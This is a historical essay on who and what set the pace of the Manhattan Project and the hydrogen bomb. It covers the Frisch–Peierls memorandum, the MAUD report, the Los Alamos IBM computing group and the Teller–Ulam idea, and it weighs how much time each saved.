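In March 1939 Fermi and George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, approached the US Navy, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account. Fermi had won the Nobel Prize four months earlier, but the approach did not lead to a programme. Szilard then turned to Einstein, an old friend who had more standing than any other living scientist. They wrote a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939.

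Ten weeks passed before Roosevelt heard about Einstein's letter. On 11 October Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, read to him from a covering letter and explained Einstein's main points. Gosling writes that Roosevelt worried about finding the money, then changed his mind over breakfast the next day. He appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, and it had met by 21 October. It soon recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940 the government provided $6,000, then worth about £1,500, which was less than Power Jets had started with.

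Einstein's reputation had got the physicists into the president's office, but it could not make up for the missing estimate. Nagamiya notes that people believed a bomb would need several tons of natural uranium. In 1939 Fermi, whose experiments the $6,000 was meant to support, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". A cautious official who asked the best available expert would have received a discouraging answer, so the committee's slowness is not very surprising.

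Wellerstein thinks that something like the committee might have started without the letter, and that the United States might have built a bomb even without the committee. Gosling treats Roosevelt's approval as the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project, but the first decision wasn't necessarily an essential one. Gosling also says that private foundations paid for most of the uranium research of 1939 and 1940, so Fermi's experiments would probably have continued without that approval, though with less graphite.

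The committee set up in response to Einstein's letter may even have caused some delay. When British reports on the bomb reached Washington in 1941, they went to its chairman, Briggs.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

The missing estimate came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham. Frisch, an Austrian, had worked out the physics of fission with his aunt, Lise Meitner, over Christmas 1938. Peierls was a German theoretical physicist. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, explains that Britain classed both men as enemy aliens but let them study nuclear physics because officials considered it less sensitive than radar.

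Physicists had two reasons to think that a bomb was impractical. First, only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (type of uranium atom) that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Second, uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, so it seemed natural to slow the neutrons down, as a reactor does. But in a bomb, a slow-neutron reaction would heat the uranium and push it apart before much of it had split.

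Frisch and Peierls got round both objections by considering only uranium-235. According to Shifman (2020), in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, a popular account that reconstructs some of the dialogue, Frisch raised the idea in Peierls's office in February 1940. Peierls had already derived a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, but had not put numbers into it. Within days, and without the kind of punched-card machines later used at Los Alamos, they calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams.

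The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) told the government that about a pound of uranium-235 could destroy the centre of a big city. Nobody had separated more than a trace of the isotope, but Frisch and Peierls thought the cost of doing so was "certainly not prohibitive". Their insight was that a weapon that had seemed to require tons of uranium might fit in an aeroplane.

The accepted critical mass for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 46 kilograms, about 77 times what Frisch and Peierls estimated. Mark Chadwick traces the error to their value for the probability that a fast neutron splits a nucleus, which was about eight times too high. They seem to have relied on a French measurement of something else, and they apparently overlooked a much better measurement in a 1939 paper they knew. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, had noticed that measurement and realised that their critical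 mass must be too small.

Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds the analysis "fundamentally sound". The important question was whether a bomb needed kilograms or tons of uranium, and an aeroplane can carry 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls wrote that the critical size was the only real uncertainty, and suggested settling it by separating a small sample.

The error did make the industrial side look too easy. Frisch and Peierls thought that separation might take several months in the best case, in a plant small enough to escape notice, but isotope separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The correct figure of 46 kilograms probably would not have put everyone off, because the estimates soon rose and the governments carried on. By mid-1941 British scientists had settled on about ten kilograms, and that November an American panel gave a range of 2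 to 100.

The evidence suggests that Frisch's question was much less obvious to other physicists than he later thought. He called the idea "reasonably obvious" and assumed that some German had probably had it too. American physicists had the same published data and more people, yet in May 1941, 14 months after the memorandum, a National Academy of Sciences panel discussed a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons. Gosling says it was already known in 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons, while Ord says the American programme missed this for two years, until the British explained it. The panel's report suggests that Ord is closer to the truth, at least about the people advising the government. Peierls, whom Shifman quotes, believed that Heisenberg and his colleagues never made a careful estimate of the critical size. Only the Soviet programme clearly worked out for itself that a bomb needed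 fast neutrons.

So other people took a week to rediscover the chain reaction once they knew about fission, and more than a year to rediscover the fast-neutron bomb. The comparison is imperfect because Americans had been in touch with the British scientists since the autumn of 1940, though those contacts should have shortened the gap. It is also possible that the question was easy but few people had a reason to ask it. Fermi was trying to build a reactor, so he was right to think about natural uranium and slow neutrons.

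Frisch and Peierls had almost no standing with the government, so they gave their paper to Mark Oliphant, the Australian head of their department. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* reports that Oliphant sent their paper to Henry Tizard, the official whose letter had helped Whittle's bankers, and that Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to form a committee. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on it because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to be consultants.

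The committee was at work within a few months, whereas Whittle had waited six years for his first backers. Britain was at war in 1940, which explains much of the difference, and it helped that Oliphant ran a physics department. But Frisch and Peierls also had a claim that was easier to check. The only way to settle the argument about Whittle's compressor in 1930 was to build one, but in 1940 James Chadwick could test the disputed number with the cyclotron (a particle accelerator) he already had in Liverpool, and he began to do so with Frisch's help.

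### The report in the safe

Thomson's group, codenamed MAUD, spent about 15 months taking measurements and studying ways to separate isotopes. The MAUD Committee (1941) urged the government to start building atomic weapons and to work with the Americans. It thought a bomb could be ready in about two years and would probably be decisive in the war.

The Americans had meanwhile reorganised. In June 1940, as France was falling, Vannevar Bush, who ran a scientific foundation in Washington, took less than ten minutes to get Roosevelt to approve a National Defense Research Committee, with Bush as its head. Bush took over Briggs's committee and freed it from relying on the military for funds. He also barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which kept out Szilard and the other Hungarians who had started the effort.

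Early in 1941, Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, began to campaign for faster work. His laboratory at Berkeley had just identified plutonium, which would be easier to separate than uranium-235. One of the people he won over, the physicist Karl Compton, warned Bush that Briggs was too slow and that the British were ahead, though he thought they had fewer and less able scientists. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which Compton's brother Arthur led. The panel reported in May that a bomb was possible at some point, but certainly not before 1945, and in a second report in July it could not promise any immediate applications.

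Ord complains that Bush, like Briggs, held the programme back, and he is partly right. Bush left Briggs in charge after several good scientists had complained about him, and he could have asked the British in the autumn of 1940 what they knew. But Bush had to choose between uranium and projects such as radar, which had obvious military uses. He had twice asked the country's best physicists whether uranium would matter in the coming war, and they had not said yes either time. His caution resembles the Air Ministry's in 1930, except that the evidence he needed already existed in another country.

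Bush received that evidence a few days after the second Academy report, when his committee's London office forwarded a draft of the MAUD report in mid-July 1941. Gosling says that Bush and his deputy, the Harvard president James Conant, went to work on it immediately. They added Fermi to the uranium committee and told Arthur Compton to review the question again, this time working out the critical mass and the power of the explosion.

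According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the British had heard nothing for several weeks when Oliphant flew to Washington and discovered that Briggs, "this inarticulate and unimpressive man", had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant then went to Berkeley and told Lawrence, and the message reached Bush through Lawrence. Szilard said after the war that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and award the first one to Oliphant.

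It is hard to say how long the reports had been in the safe. Ord's figure of five months fits the museum's date of March 1941 for the MAUD report. The finished version seems to have been there for less time, judging by Gosling's dates and the museum's own figure of several weeks. Briggs may well have had earlier papers from the committee.

Bush and Conant already had the draft, so Briggs was not blocking the only route to Roosevelt. Either Oliphant or the London office may have been enough, so judging each by what would have happened without it gives both too little credit. Bush might have acted on the draft without Oliphant, and Oliphant and Lawrence would probably have forced a decision a few weeks later without the London office. Without either, the programme might have drifted until Pearl Harbor, and perhaps well beyond. Oliphant's visit probably saved between a few weeks and a few months.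 He may have been most useful in turning cautious interest into firm interest. By September, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Conant was saying that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got".

Fermi, the most capable physicist in the American programme, had not been much help to Oliphant in speeding it up. Byers cites an account of an earlier visit in 1941, when Oliphant found that Fermi had no interest in bombs and only wanted to know whether a reactor would work.

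Wellerstein regards the British push as decisive. The Academy's July report is good evidence for his view, because it shows that the American panels were still lukewarm even after Lawrence's plutonium proposal and nearly two years of work by Briggs's committee. But according to Mark Chadwick, Conant later credited Lawrence's proposal as well as the British, so the MAUD report was perhaps not the only cause.

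Ord's estimate that individuals shifted the date by up to a year or more mostly concerns different people from those Wellerstein discusses, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the American government involved, but describes what Szilard obtained as "quite limited". If anyone before 1942 saved the project a year, it was most likely Frisch and Peierls, but neither is among the sixteen people on Ord's list. The list does include Briggs, who put the British reports in a safe, and Oliphant, who went looking for them.

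The one-year delay is only a guess. Without the memorandum, the Americans might have reached the same conclusion during 1942, when the war had made more money available and Lawrence's work on plutonium had advanced. But a year's delay in 1941 would not necessarily have meant a bomb in July 1946, because Japan might have surrendered first, and Congress might not have kept paying for such a large industrial project then.

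### Seventy-nine months

Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the first test of a bomb took place in July 1945. The 79 months between divide up as follows:

| From | To | Months | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | First meeting of Briggs's committee, October 1939 | 10 | Basic research, and getting the president's attention |
| October 1939 | Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | 5 | Nobody had a realistic idea of how small a bomb could be |
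| March 1940 | Draft MAUD report reaches Bush, July 1941 | 16 | Measurements and engineering studies, mostly in Britain |
| July 1941 | Roosevelt's approval, 9 October 1941 | 3 | Persuasion |
| October 1941 | Appointment of Groves, September 1942 | 11 | Checking, pilot studies and organisation |
| September 1942 | First test, July 1945 | 34 | Building the plants and developing the bombs |

About 19 months passed between the memorandum and Roosevelt's approval. Persuasion took about a fifth of that time, if it means the time when the argument was ready but the people in charge had not yet accepted it. This includes the three months from July to October 1941 and whatever time Oliphant and Tizard needed in the spring of 1940. For most of the rest, British scientists were finding out whether Frisch and Peierls were right. This work also made the MAUD report convincing, so an advocate who started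 earlier would have had less evidence to present.

Two American scientists attended some of the MAUD committee's meetings. If the US government had paid attention to the British work from the autumn of 1940 onward, it might have started its own measurements then. By this harsher count, up to 12 of the 19 months were wasted, though some would have been lost anyway, because in late 1940 the British did not yet have a reliable estimate of the critical mass either.

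Roosevelt also approved less than the usual story implies. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* explains that he told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and to find out what a bomb would cost, but not to start production without asking him again. Ord therefore counts the period up to September 1942 as one of minor commitment. Arthur Compton's third report, which broadly confirmed the British conclusions, went to Roosevelt on 27 November 1941. Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, by which time the country was at war and Bush had gone ahead with the engineering studies. The reply was a handwritten OK, with advice to Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

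## The punched-card calculations at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs, opened in the spring of 1943. The Department of Energy's *Computers* explains that the laboratory had too little uranium-235 and plutonium to use up in experiments, so its physicists had to test the main features of their designs by calculation. Once they had settled on the equations and a method, most of the remaining work was arithmetic, far too much for any one person to do.

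The laboratory's computing groups are therefore a good place to study calculation throughput more or less on its own. They are also the subject of a well-known story about Richard Feynman, then an obscure physicist in his twenties. He took over a group that had been slow for months and, by his account, it became nearly ten times as fast.

### One operation per person

In 1943 a "computer" was usually a person. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how the physicists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, who had organised hand computing at Berkeley, started a computing group at Los Alamos with about a dozen volunteers. Many were married to scientists, and many had degrees in mathematics or science. The group eventually grew to 25, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. Its members used electromechanical desk calculators about the size of a typewriter.

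Mary Frankel, Stanley's wife, was the first supervisor and wrote the instructions. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, gives the example of averaging two numbers. Her sheet would have four rows: the first number, with a note of where to find it; the second number; their sum; and the sum divided by two. She had to break every calculation into steps this small, but several people could then work on different parts at once. Each human computer checked her figures twice before a supervisor looked at them, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017).

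The mathematician Donald Flanders took charge in late summer and moved nearly everyone to the fastest model of calculator. Feynman and another physicist, Nicholas Metropolis, learned to repair the machines themselves instead of sending them away. These changes raised the group's output without making anyone quicker at arithmetic.

In March 1944 Frankel, Nelson and Feynman wanted to test a procedure for machines that had not yet arrived. They gave each person a single operation and had them pass index cards along. One woman only added, another only multiplied and a third only cubed. Feynman recalled in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below* that this was far faster than having each person do every step. It matched the speed the physicists expected from the machines.

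### The IBM machines

The laboratory had ordered the machines because the hand computers were falling behind on one difficult class of problem. In October 1943 Frankel and Nelson reported the delay to Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, who raised it with the laboratory's governing board. Dana Mitchell, the procurement officer, suggested buying IBM accounting machines. He had come from Columbia University, where the astronomer Wallace Eckert used them to calculate orbits. According to *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, a history of the laboratory's early years, Mitchell estimated that a calculation that took six to eight months by hand would take three or four weeks by machine. Bethe had seen Eckert's laboratory too, so someone else would probably have suggested the machines before long.

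When the machines arrived on 4 April 1944, the laboratory wanted to use them for implosion instead of their original purpose. It was turning to this different way of setting off a bomb partly because John von Neumann, an influential mathematician, had urged it. A deck of punched cards held the numbers that described the simulated bomb at one instant. Operators carried the deck through about a dozen steps on different machines, which multiplied, added, sorted or copied. This produced the numbers for the next instant, and the operators then repeated the process. The hand computers did the parts that were too awkward for the machines.

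IBM could not send anyone to install its equipment at a secret laboratory, so Frankel, Nelson and Feynman assembled it from wiring diagrams. John Johnston, an IBM repairman whom the Army had drafted, arrived a few days later and finished the job. He was stuck on one machine for three days, until Feynman mentioned a bent part that he had noticed but been afraid to straighten.

Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on punched-card machines. She worked out how to wire them for each operation, and trained and supervised about 20 operators, who worked in three shifts. According to Scientific American's *Meet the Woman Who Supervised the Computations That Proved an Atomic Bomb*, she had found similar work boring and did not want the job, but Feynman talked her into it. In his own story of the group, Feynman credits Frankel with the program and does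 not mention her.

Feynman also arranged a race between the machines and the hand computers. The people kept up for about two days before they tired. The machines' main advantage was that they could run day and night. At equal speed, three shifts instead of one would triple the output. Mitchell's ninefold figure was much higher, but he was considering a different problem and people who did not yet work as an assembly line.

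### How much faster the group became

Feynman recalled that the IBM group had done three problems in nine months before he took over, and then did nine in three months. The rate rose from one problem every three months to three every month, so the ratio is exactly nine. The archival histories give a smaller one:

| Source of the figures | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 |
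| Archer | Fewer than 1 a month | 12 problems, April to July 1945 | More than 3 |
| Lewis for before, Archer for after | 8 problems, April to December 1944 | 12 problems, April to July 1945 | 3.4 |

Everyone agrees that the group was solving about three problems a month at the end. They disagree about how slow it had been before, and a count based on documents seems more reliable on this than a thirty-year-old memory. Feynman's talk also isn't quite consistent, because he quotes a colleague who put the group's output shortly before the test at nearly two problems a month.

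Still, the ninefold figure has some basis. Lewis writes that the first problem took three months, as does Seidel in the *Physics Today* article *From Mars to Minerva*. That matches Feynman's starting rate of one problem every three months. Archer, however, writes that the first problem was finished in May, after less than two months. Perhaps Feynman remembered the pace of the first problem as the pace of the whole year. If the first problem did take three months, the group finished the other seven problems of 1944 in about six months, so it had already sped up a good deal under Frankel, Nelson and Livesay.

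Bethe removed Frankel in January 1945. Histories differ on Feynman's role after that. According to Archer, Feynman took over from Frankel in overseeing the calculations and was acting head of the group in April and May, while Nelson was in hospital after breaking his leg skiing. Lewis writes that Nelson led the group, with Metropolis as his deputy and Feynman as a consultant who got on well with the operators. Output did not improve immediately, and the group finished nothing in March.

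### Where the gain came from

Overlapping the runs produced the part of the gain that is easiest to measure. While one deck of cards was in the multiplier, most of the other machines stood idle. The group gave each problem its own colour of card and ran two or three at a time, each at a different stage. This could at most double or triple the output, which would account for most of a 3.4-fold gain. If the true gain was ninefold, something else must have contributed a factor of at least three. The Department of Energy credits Feynman with the coloured cards, Lewis credits the operators, and Feynman says "we".

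Overlapping the runs did not shorten the wait for any one answer. Shortly before the test, the physicist Robert Christy asked for one result within about a month. He reasoned that a group that finished nearly two problems a month needed only two or three weeks for each. Feynman told him it was impossible, because the group was running several problems at once and each took much longer than that. On Archer's figures, the group finished a problem about every ten days, so with three in progress each would have taken a month. The operators put everything else aside and got Christy his answer in time.

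They managed it partly by finding a better way to correct mistakes. Seidel reports that the group had to repeat perhaps a third of its calculations. The operators noticed that a wrong number at first spoiled only the cards next to it, then spread a little further with each cycle. So they reran a small deck of ten or so cards from around the mistake instead of the whole deck of about 50. The small deck moved through the machines faster, so it could catch up with the main deck and replace the bad cards. Even if this had ended all repetition, it would have raised output by only about a third. Feynman was away at the time because his wife had just died. When he came back and objected to the extra colours, they told him to get out and wait for an explanation. By then the group could evidently do its most urgent work without him.

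Better machines also helped, but the group began using them in November 1944, five months before its output jumped, so they do not explain the timing of the jump. Johnston had seen a prototype at IBM that could multiply three numbers at once, and in June 1944 Nelson persuaded the company to build some for Los Alamos, including two that could also divide. Until then, operators had divided by finding a card with the reciprocal and multiplying by it.

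The timing fits Feynman's own explanation better. The operators were mostly young army technicians, and nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Feynman asked for permission to tell them, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got it from the security officers. Feynman then gave them a lecture, probably in April 1945. He recalled a "complete transformation", with the technicians working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. Nobody gave the hand computers a similar explanation, so they might have made a useful comparison, but their jobs varied too much for anyone to count their output in the same way.

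The lecture may not fully explain the improvement, because Feynman had also replaced Frankel as supervisor. Frankel had become so fascinated by the machines that he spent his time making one print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. Lewis adds that Frankel reportedly worked badly with the technicians. Some of the improvement under Feynman was probably recovery from months of neglect.

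### Intelligence or management

Most of the gain seems to have come from project management, which includes dividing and ordering the work, but management and insight overlapped somewhat. *Feynman's War* (Galison, 1998) describes how Feynman organised the calculation into repetitive, rule-based steps in an efficient order, which is hard to do well without understanding the equations. The coloured cards and small repair decks were also insights, if minor ones.

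But the group had not been short of intelligence. Frankel was clever enough to design the system that he later neglected. The technicians' unit had the highest average score in the Army on the general classification test, and one of the operators, John Kemeny, went on to co-invent the programming language BASIC. They had been just as bright in 1944, when they were punching numbers they did not understand. They needed to be told the purpose of the work. Telling them took no great intellect, but it required a director with enough standing to get the secrecy rules relaxed.

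Individual speed at arithmetic contributed almost nothing to the calculations, because a table of the properties of a single material filled 1,000 cards. It was useful in conversation, and Bethe was remarkably quick. To square a number near 50, he subtracted its distance below 50 from 25, multiplied by 100 and added the square of the distance, so 48 squared was 2,300 plus 4. He and Feynman raced each other to answers, and after several years of practice Feynman won perhaps one race in four.

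Intelligence saved more time when it made a calculation unnecessary. In May 1945 IBM opened a second computing laboratory in New York to help Los Alamos with a problem about radiation. The laboratory completed two time steps a day and mailed the results to New Mexico. Los Alamos eventually dropped the arrangement because it was slower than solving the equations analytically, with algebra and calculus instead of step-by-step arithmetic. Similarly, before Los Alamos opened, Feynman visited a group in Chicago that had been working on a problem for three months, and they solved it in half an hour using a different approach he suggested.

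### What set the date of the test

Tripling the output of the IBM group probably did not bring the first test forward, because by the spring of 1945 the main constraint seems to have been the supply of plutonium. Gosling reports that plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May, and that Groves had to give up his hope of an implosion weapon in the first half of the year.

Plutonium does not explain the exact date, though. SAH Archipedia, an online encyclopedia of American architecture, attributes the postponement from 4 July to delays in casting the explosive parts, and says the final date was chosen to coincide with the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders. In *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*, Bainbridge recalls a more ordinary process, in which the head of every division gave the earliest date their work could be ready on 30 June, and the committee moved the test from 13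 July to 16 July. These accounts are compatible, since politicians may have wanted a mid-July test that the laboratory could only just manage.

If the group had stayed at its 1944 pace, it would have finished three or four problems between April and July instead of twelve. The physicists would have had a less reliable prediction of the explosion's power, but they were about to measure that anyway. Christy's urgent problem ran alone on the machines, so overlapping runs did not speed it up. On this evidence, the speed-up brought the test forward by a few weeks at most, and quite possibly not at all.

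The case for the machines themselves is stronger. Their simulations in 1944 helped the laboratory reject one design and choose another, and *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First* says engineers built the chosen design because it was the only one with detailed predictions. If the hand computers had been only three times slower than the machines, they would have finished two or three problems by the end of 1944 instead of eight. At Mitchell's estimate of six to eight months each, they would have finished one. The laboratory would have had to choose later or with much less evidence, and a delay of several months could easily have lasted past the point when the plutonium was ready. If so, the procurement officer's suggestion in October 1943 saved the project more time than anything Feynman did for the group in 1945.

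## Teller, Ulam and the hydrogen bomb

Edward Teller (1908–2003), a Hungarian physicist, spent much of the 1940s trying to get the United States to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from joining light atomic nuclei and needs an atomic bomb to set it off. President Truman backed the work in January 1950. Within months, calculations showed that Teller's scheme would almost certainly fail, and nobody had a better one until the spring of 1951.

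Unlike Whittle, Frisch and Peierls, who had sound ideas but needed support, Teller had support for more than a year before he had a sound idea. His case shows what official approval can achieve without the necessary insight.

### Eight years with the wrong scheme

Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, trace the project to the autumn of 1941, when Fermi suggested to Teller that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start fusion. Teller was sceptical at first, but by July 1942 he had a scheme, which he presented in Berkeley to theorists whom Oppenheimer had invited to discuss the atomic bomb. According to *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, the group thought after two days that it had nearly solved the problem of the atomic bomb, and turned eagerly to Teller's scheme. By the end of the conference it realised that the atomic bomb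 would take a great deal of work and have to come first.

Teller kept working on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, which somewhat hindered the rest of the laboratory. Bethe recalls in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, that Teller declined to lead the detailed calculations for implosion. The laboratory brought in British physicists to help with them, including Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

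After the war the new director, Norris Bradbury, asked Teller to stay. Teller (1983), in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, says he would have stayed for either a concentrated effort on the hydrogen bomb or at least twelve atomic tests a year. Bradbury could promise neither, and Teller left for Chicago. Bethe thinks both demands were unrealistic, because the theoretical division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946.

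Teller continued to advise the laboratory. He thought of two other designs, in 1946 and 1947, but one looked unworkable and the other was for a relatively small weapon. His original scheme remained the main one. Invention & Technology's *We Knew That If We Succeeded* describes his great strength as promoting an interesting idea for years after the people who thought of it had moved on, but the idea he promoted in this case was wrong.

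After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the campaign for a hydrogen bomb moved quickly. Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, describes how Teller, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an intensive effort. The commission's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, advised against it. Strauss asked an official whether Truman knew that a hydrogen bomb might be possible. Truman did not, but he sent back word that Strauss should "go to it and fast".

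On 31 January 1950 three senior officials brought Truman their recommendation. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman and one of the three, began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him off and signed. General Omar Bradley recalled that Truman had already made up his mind, because he thought it intolerable that the Soviet Union might have the weapon alone.

In *Edward Teller in the public arena*, published in Physics Today, Harold Brown and Michael May, two former directors of the weapons laboratory Teller helped found, write that he was "as often an instrument as an influence" on policy. That seems fair in the case of the hydrogen bomb. Strauss and McMahon probably needed a respected physicist who believed in the bomb, but people were persuaded mostly by the Soviet test.

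Truman had approved an attempt to find out whether the bomb was feasible. Bethe said in 1954, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that at the time there was "really no clear technical program that could be followed".

### A calculation that ruled something out

Confidence in the scheme rested partly on calculations that Teller's group had made between 1944 and 1946. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish mathematician at Los Alamos, checked them on his own initiative in 1950. He and a colleague, Cornelius Everett, worked by hand and soon found that the earlier results were wrong and that the scheme would need an extraordinary amount of a very scarce nuclear material. That summer Ulam and Fermi found further problems. A check on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, then persuaded nearly everyone except Teller and the Princeton physicist John Wheeler.

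Ulam and Everett could do this with desk calculators because they could show that the bomb would fail by finding just one necessary stage of the explosion that did not work. Showing that it would work required calculating every stage, which von Neumann thought would take a hundred or more human computers several years.

The laboratory had meant to wait for better computers. It planned a full calculation in September 1948 and had nearly finished the mathematics by December 1949, but no adequate computer was available until mid-1952. Without Ulam's check, Los Alamos might have gone on believing in the scheme for another two years. Nothing technical would have prevented someone from making a similar check in 1947.

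Earlier, more calculation had not helped. ENIAC ran a greatly simplified version of the problem in 1945 and 1946, but the results were inconclusive and may have made the scheme look more practical than it was.

Meanwhile, the laboratory worked six-day weeks. Hundreds of people spent a year preparing a Pacific test of a different part of Teller's scheme, and most of them carried on after Ulam's results had made the whole scheme doubtful. The device worked in May 1951, but Bethe says the test had lost most of its purpose by then. This was the clearest harm from winning approval too early. But the theoretical division also grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, and the government opened a test site in Nevada, so Los Alamos was much better prepared to use a new idea when a more promising one came.

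### The idea of 1951, and who had it

On 9 March 1951 Teller and Ulam described the first half of a new idea for the hydrogen bomb in a joint report. Ulam had come to it while studying atomic bombs. Within a month Teller added the second half, and the physicist Frederic de Hoffmann did a preliminary check. The idea replaced the old scheme, and Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952.

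| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley conference, July 1942 | Truman's decision, January 1950 | 90 |
| January 1950 | Teller–Ulam report, March 1951 | 13 |
| March 1951 | Mike test, November 1952 | 20 |

Mike weighed about 82 tons, so no aircraft could carry it. In the spring of 1954, three years after the Teller-Ulam idea, Los Alamos tested bombs that aircraft could carry. Later, lighter versions helped make long-range missiles worth building.

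The idea needed very little advocacy. In June 1951 Teller presented it to the General Advisory Committee in Princeton, and the committee that had opposed his programme in 1949 gave it more money than Los Alamos had asked for. Oppenheimer said later that the committee would never have opposed the bomb if this had been the proposal in 1949.

Teller and Ulam disliked each other, and their colleagues still disagreed decades later about who deserved the credit. Mark Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, collected the opinions of scientists who took part. On average they gave Teller 64% of the credit and Ulam 36%, but with a spread of 30 points either way, the average isn't very informative. Two of Teller's former doctoral students gave him all the credit, while another colleague gave it all to Ulam.

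Both men also claimed more as they grew older. Time's *The Work of Many Men* reports that in 1955 Teller acknowledged an imaginative suggestion by Ulam, and said he was ashamed that he had let de Hoffmann leave his own name off a report. By 1979 Teller was saying that he had known the solution before 15 January 1951, probably in December, which would be before Ulam's suggestion. Ulam told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1962 that his own idea dated from early January. Kenneth Ford, a physicist on the project, writes in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) that Ulam's idea almost surely dated from February.

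Bethe's account makes Teller's later version hard to believe. Bethe remembered that Teller was desperate between October 1950 and January 1951 and kept proposing complicated ways to save the old scheme. But Bethe, Bradbury and Carson Mark, who then led the theoretical division, all gave Teller the larger share of the credit for the new idea.

The physicist Richard Garwin thought Ulam deserved credit "for provoking Teller to do a real calculation". If so, Ulam may have saved more time than his share of the idea suggests, because he removed the main reason for continuing with the wrong scheme and then prompted Teller, who completed the right one.

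### Four lost years, or none

Teller blamed the delay on a lack of support. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that "moral support" from people like Oppenheimer could have kept enough scientists at Los Alamos after the war. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes his estimate that the bomb would then have come "just about four years earlier". He had given Congress a figure of four years and five months, counting every month from September 1945 to February 1950 as lost. He did not mention that he had left Los Alamos himself in 1946, or that in 1947 he had suggested putting off work on his own scheme for two years.

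Other well-informed people agreed with much of this. Wheeler called the early effort "shamefully inadequate" and also thought it had caused a delay of about four years. Von Neumann, who knew the computing problem as well as anyone, said that the laboratory had resumed in 1950 almost exactly where it stopped in 1946. Bethe replied that the theoretical division had spent about half its time on hydrogen bombs between 1946 and 1949. Both accounts could be true, since the division was so small that half its time was not much.

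Bethe mainly argued that extra effort would have gone into the wrong scheme. He found the new idea about as surprising as the discovery of fission. He pointed out that before 1939, a physicist looking for a way to release nuclear energy would have worked on almost anything except radiochemistry, the field that led to fission. He thought it would be folly for governments to count on similar miracles in other projects.

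This is convincing as a warning to governments, but Bethe probably exaggerated how unpredictable the idea was. He believed Teller's despair over the failed scheme had stimulated the invention. The joint report came less than a year after Ulam's first results, so a larger programme that discovered the failure in 1947 might have led to the same despair and idea a few years sooner. Bethe admitted this was possible but saw no reason to expect it. Garwin thought Teller had hit on "something everyone should have known", and another physicist has since argued that parts of the idea appear in an earlier Los Alamos paper by Emil Konopinski.

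Bethe had a second argument, which does not depend on how surprising the idea was. He listed four things that a successful programme needed:

| Requirement | When Los Alamos had it, by Bethe's account |
|---|---|
| A workable idea | March to April 1951 |
| A large enough team | Theoretical division: 8 scientists in 1946, 35 by the end of 1950 |
| Efficient and adaptable atomic bombs | 1950 or 1951 |
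| Fast computers | From 1951, with a better one at Los Alamos in early 1952 |

If somebody had thought of the idea in 1947, the laboratory might still have had to wait until the middle of 1950 for good enough atomic bombs. If it then took the same 20 months, it would have tested the device in about March 1952, eight months earlier than it did. It would have saved more time if it could have done some of the work while the atomic bombs were improving.

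Teller's best reply is that these conditions depended on support too. A larger laboratory would have built better atomic bombs sooner, and one of his terms for staying had been a large programme of atomic tests. But Bradbury said that Los Alamos could not have managed twelve tests a year before 1951. Most of the scientists who left in 1946 also had reasons that Oppenheimer could have done little about, such as wanting to teach or do unclassified research. Earlier support might have saved a year or two. Saving four years would have required the missing idea by about March 1947, and Teller, who thought about the problem more than anyone, did not have it then.

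### Computers or the idea

Several scientists thought the real obstacle was a shortage of computers. Anne Fitzpatrick examines this claim in detail in her dissertation, *Igniting The Light Elements* (1998), which includes the chapter *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*. She treats computing as a "critical problem", one that holds back a whole technological system. Another chapter, *Making Light of the Light Elements*, adds a further obstacle, a shortage of nuclear materials, which the scientists recognised later.

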